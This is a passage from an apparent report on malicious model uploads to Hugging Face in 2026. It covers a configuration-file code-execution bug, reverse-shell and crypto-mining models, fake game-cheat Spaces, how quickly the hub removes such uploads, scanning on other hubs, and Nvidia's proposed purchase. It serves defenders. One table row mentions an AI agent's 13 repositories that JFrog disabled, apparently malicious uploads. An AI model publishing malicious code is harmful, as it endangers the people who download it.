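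Turning off `trust_remote_code` would have protected users in this campaign, but the setting has failed before. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a bug that Pluto Security disclosed in June. The bug let a malicious configuration file run code during an ordinary load even with the option off. Defenders therefore need to check a model's small text files as well as its weights, and keep the loading library up to date.

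### How removal works in practice

The table also includes a campaign that did not involve loading a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 malicious Spaces, small applications that run on the hub and open in a browser. They led visitors to malware on other sites.

| Upload | Online from (2026) | Who found it | What Hugging Face did |
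|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell posing as Qwen2 | 27 March | Ali, 30 March | removed it after the report |
| `test-lora-weights` | early May | the hub's scanner, and Ali | flagged it; still online in September |
| `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` | 6 or 7 May | HiddenLayer, 7 May | removed it by 8 May |
| Qwen2 copies with mining software | September | Pluto Security | removed accounts after complaints; one copy remained on 31 October |
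| The AI agent's 13 repositories | 24 November | JFrog, 24 November | disabled them the same day |
| Game-cheat Spaces | mostly 29–30 November | JFrog | disabled them after the report |

Outside researchers found all six cases, and in at least four, Hugging Face acted after the researchers reported the problem. These cases make Hugging Face look more dependent on outsiders than it is, because security companies publish their own findings, and their reports would rarely include an upload that Hugging Face caught and deleted itself.

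Once somebody reports a malicious model, Hugging Face usually acts within about a day, as it did with the nullifAI files in 2025. The longer delay comes before the report. Ali counted 12 commits to the Qwen2 imitation on 27 and 28 March, each of which should have started a new scan. Some scanners still showed "Queued" on 30 March, more than a day after the last commit.

Fast removal limits the damage from one upload but doesn't necessarily end a campaign. JFrog's researchers think the people behind the Spaces expected each batch to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in the meantime. Most of the 175 accounts they used were about a year old, so a rule against new accounts would have missed them. A better warning sign was that all 3,501 pages appeared on the same day, an average of 20 per account.

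Hugging Face also removes models that could harm people other than the downloader, but these decisions are harder to predict. The hub's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the company took down a model advertised for "offensive cyber". Others with similar descriptions stayed online, including some from the same uploader, and the company did not answer questions about the difference. The fact that a model is still online does not mean Hugging Face has reviewed and approved it.

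### Other hubs and Nvidia's purchase

Other hubs face the same problem. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) examines models that run their own code on loading, on hubs including Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG. It treats options such as `trust_remote_code` as a security concern for all the hubs it covers. ModelScope's removal of accounts in the Qwen2 campaign suggests that it, too, acts on complaints.

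Ollama lists its models' digests, so it could easily compare them with published lists of malicious files. That check would have caught the copy of timdedid's model mentioned in the previous section. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning on Kaggle. Kaggle may check files without describing the process, but then its users can't tell whether a file without a warning passed a scan or was never scanned.

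Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the purchase still needed regulators' approval as of 4 December. Under the proposal, the hub would remain independent and would not favour Nvidia's chips.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The purchase would also create a conflict of interest in scanning, because Nvidia publishes models on the hub, some of them as pickles, and Hugging Face would decide which warnings to put on its owner's files.
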